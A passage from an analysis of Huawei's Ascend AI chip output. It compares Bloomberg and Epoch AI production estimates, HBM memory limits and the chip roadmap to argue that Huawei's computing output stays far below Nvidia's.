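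Bloomberg's September 2025 report, often quoted as a bullish forecast, said that Huawei planned about 600,000 910Cs for 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across all its models, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. Those 1.6 million dies are about half the 3 million needed for Epoch AI's 1.5 million units, which contain two dies each. The target also included dies that Huawei already had in stock and relied on Huawei's internal yield estimates, according to IEEE ComSoc, so it wasn't a forecast of SMIC's production.

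Bloomberg's 2025 baseline was also low. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, which carries the Bloomberg story, describes 600,000 as roughly double the 2025 level. That would be about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, less than half the 653,000 that Patel and colleagues estimated in the same month.

Huawei's roadmap gives specifications and dates but no volumes. In September 2026 the company moved the launch of its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The 970 follows in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, each with roughly double the computing power of the one before. Huawei's chairman did not explain how the company would overcome its manufacturing bottlenecks. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data center,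 half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

Launching the 960 earlier could even reduce the total computing power Huawei produces while HBM is scarce. According to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), the 960 will have 288 gigabytes of HBM, three times as much as the smaller version of the 950DT. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to go into 240,000 950DTs, worth about 120,000 H100e. The same memory would be enough for only 80,000 960s, worth about 80,000 H100e if the 960 has twice the computing power of the 950DT. But users would get better memory bandwidth per chip.

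The roadmap also doesn't close the gap in speed. The Ascend 980 should reach 7,200 trillion FP8 operations a second in 2029, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. That is about 3.6 H100e, slightly below the average chip Nvidia is producing in 2026, although the 980 should have more memory bandwidth than Rubin.

Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM production to grow quickly from a very low base. In 2026, counting only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much computing power. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to narrow to 11 times in memory but widen to 9 times in computing power per gigabyte, so Huawei would still produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. That share would rise to about 11% if Huawei smuggled ten times as much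 HBM as its Chinese suppliers provide, which Epoch AI considers implausible. In Epoch AI's most generous scenario, Chinese companies start 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and devote 30% of them to HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.
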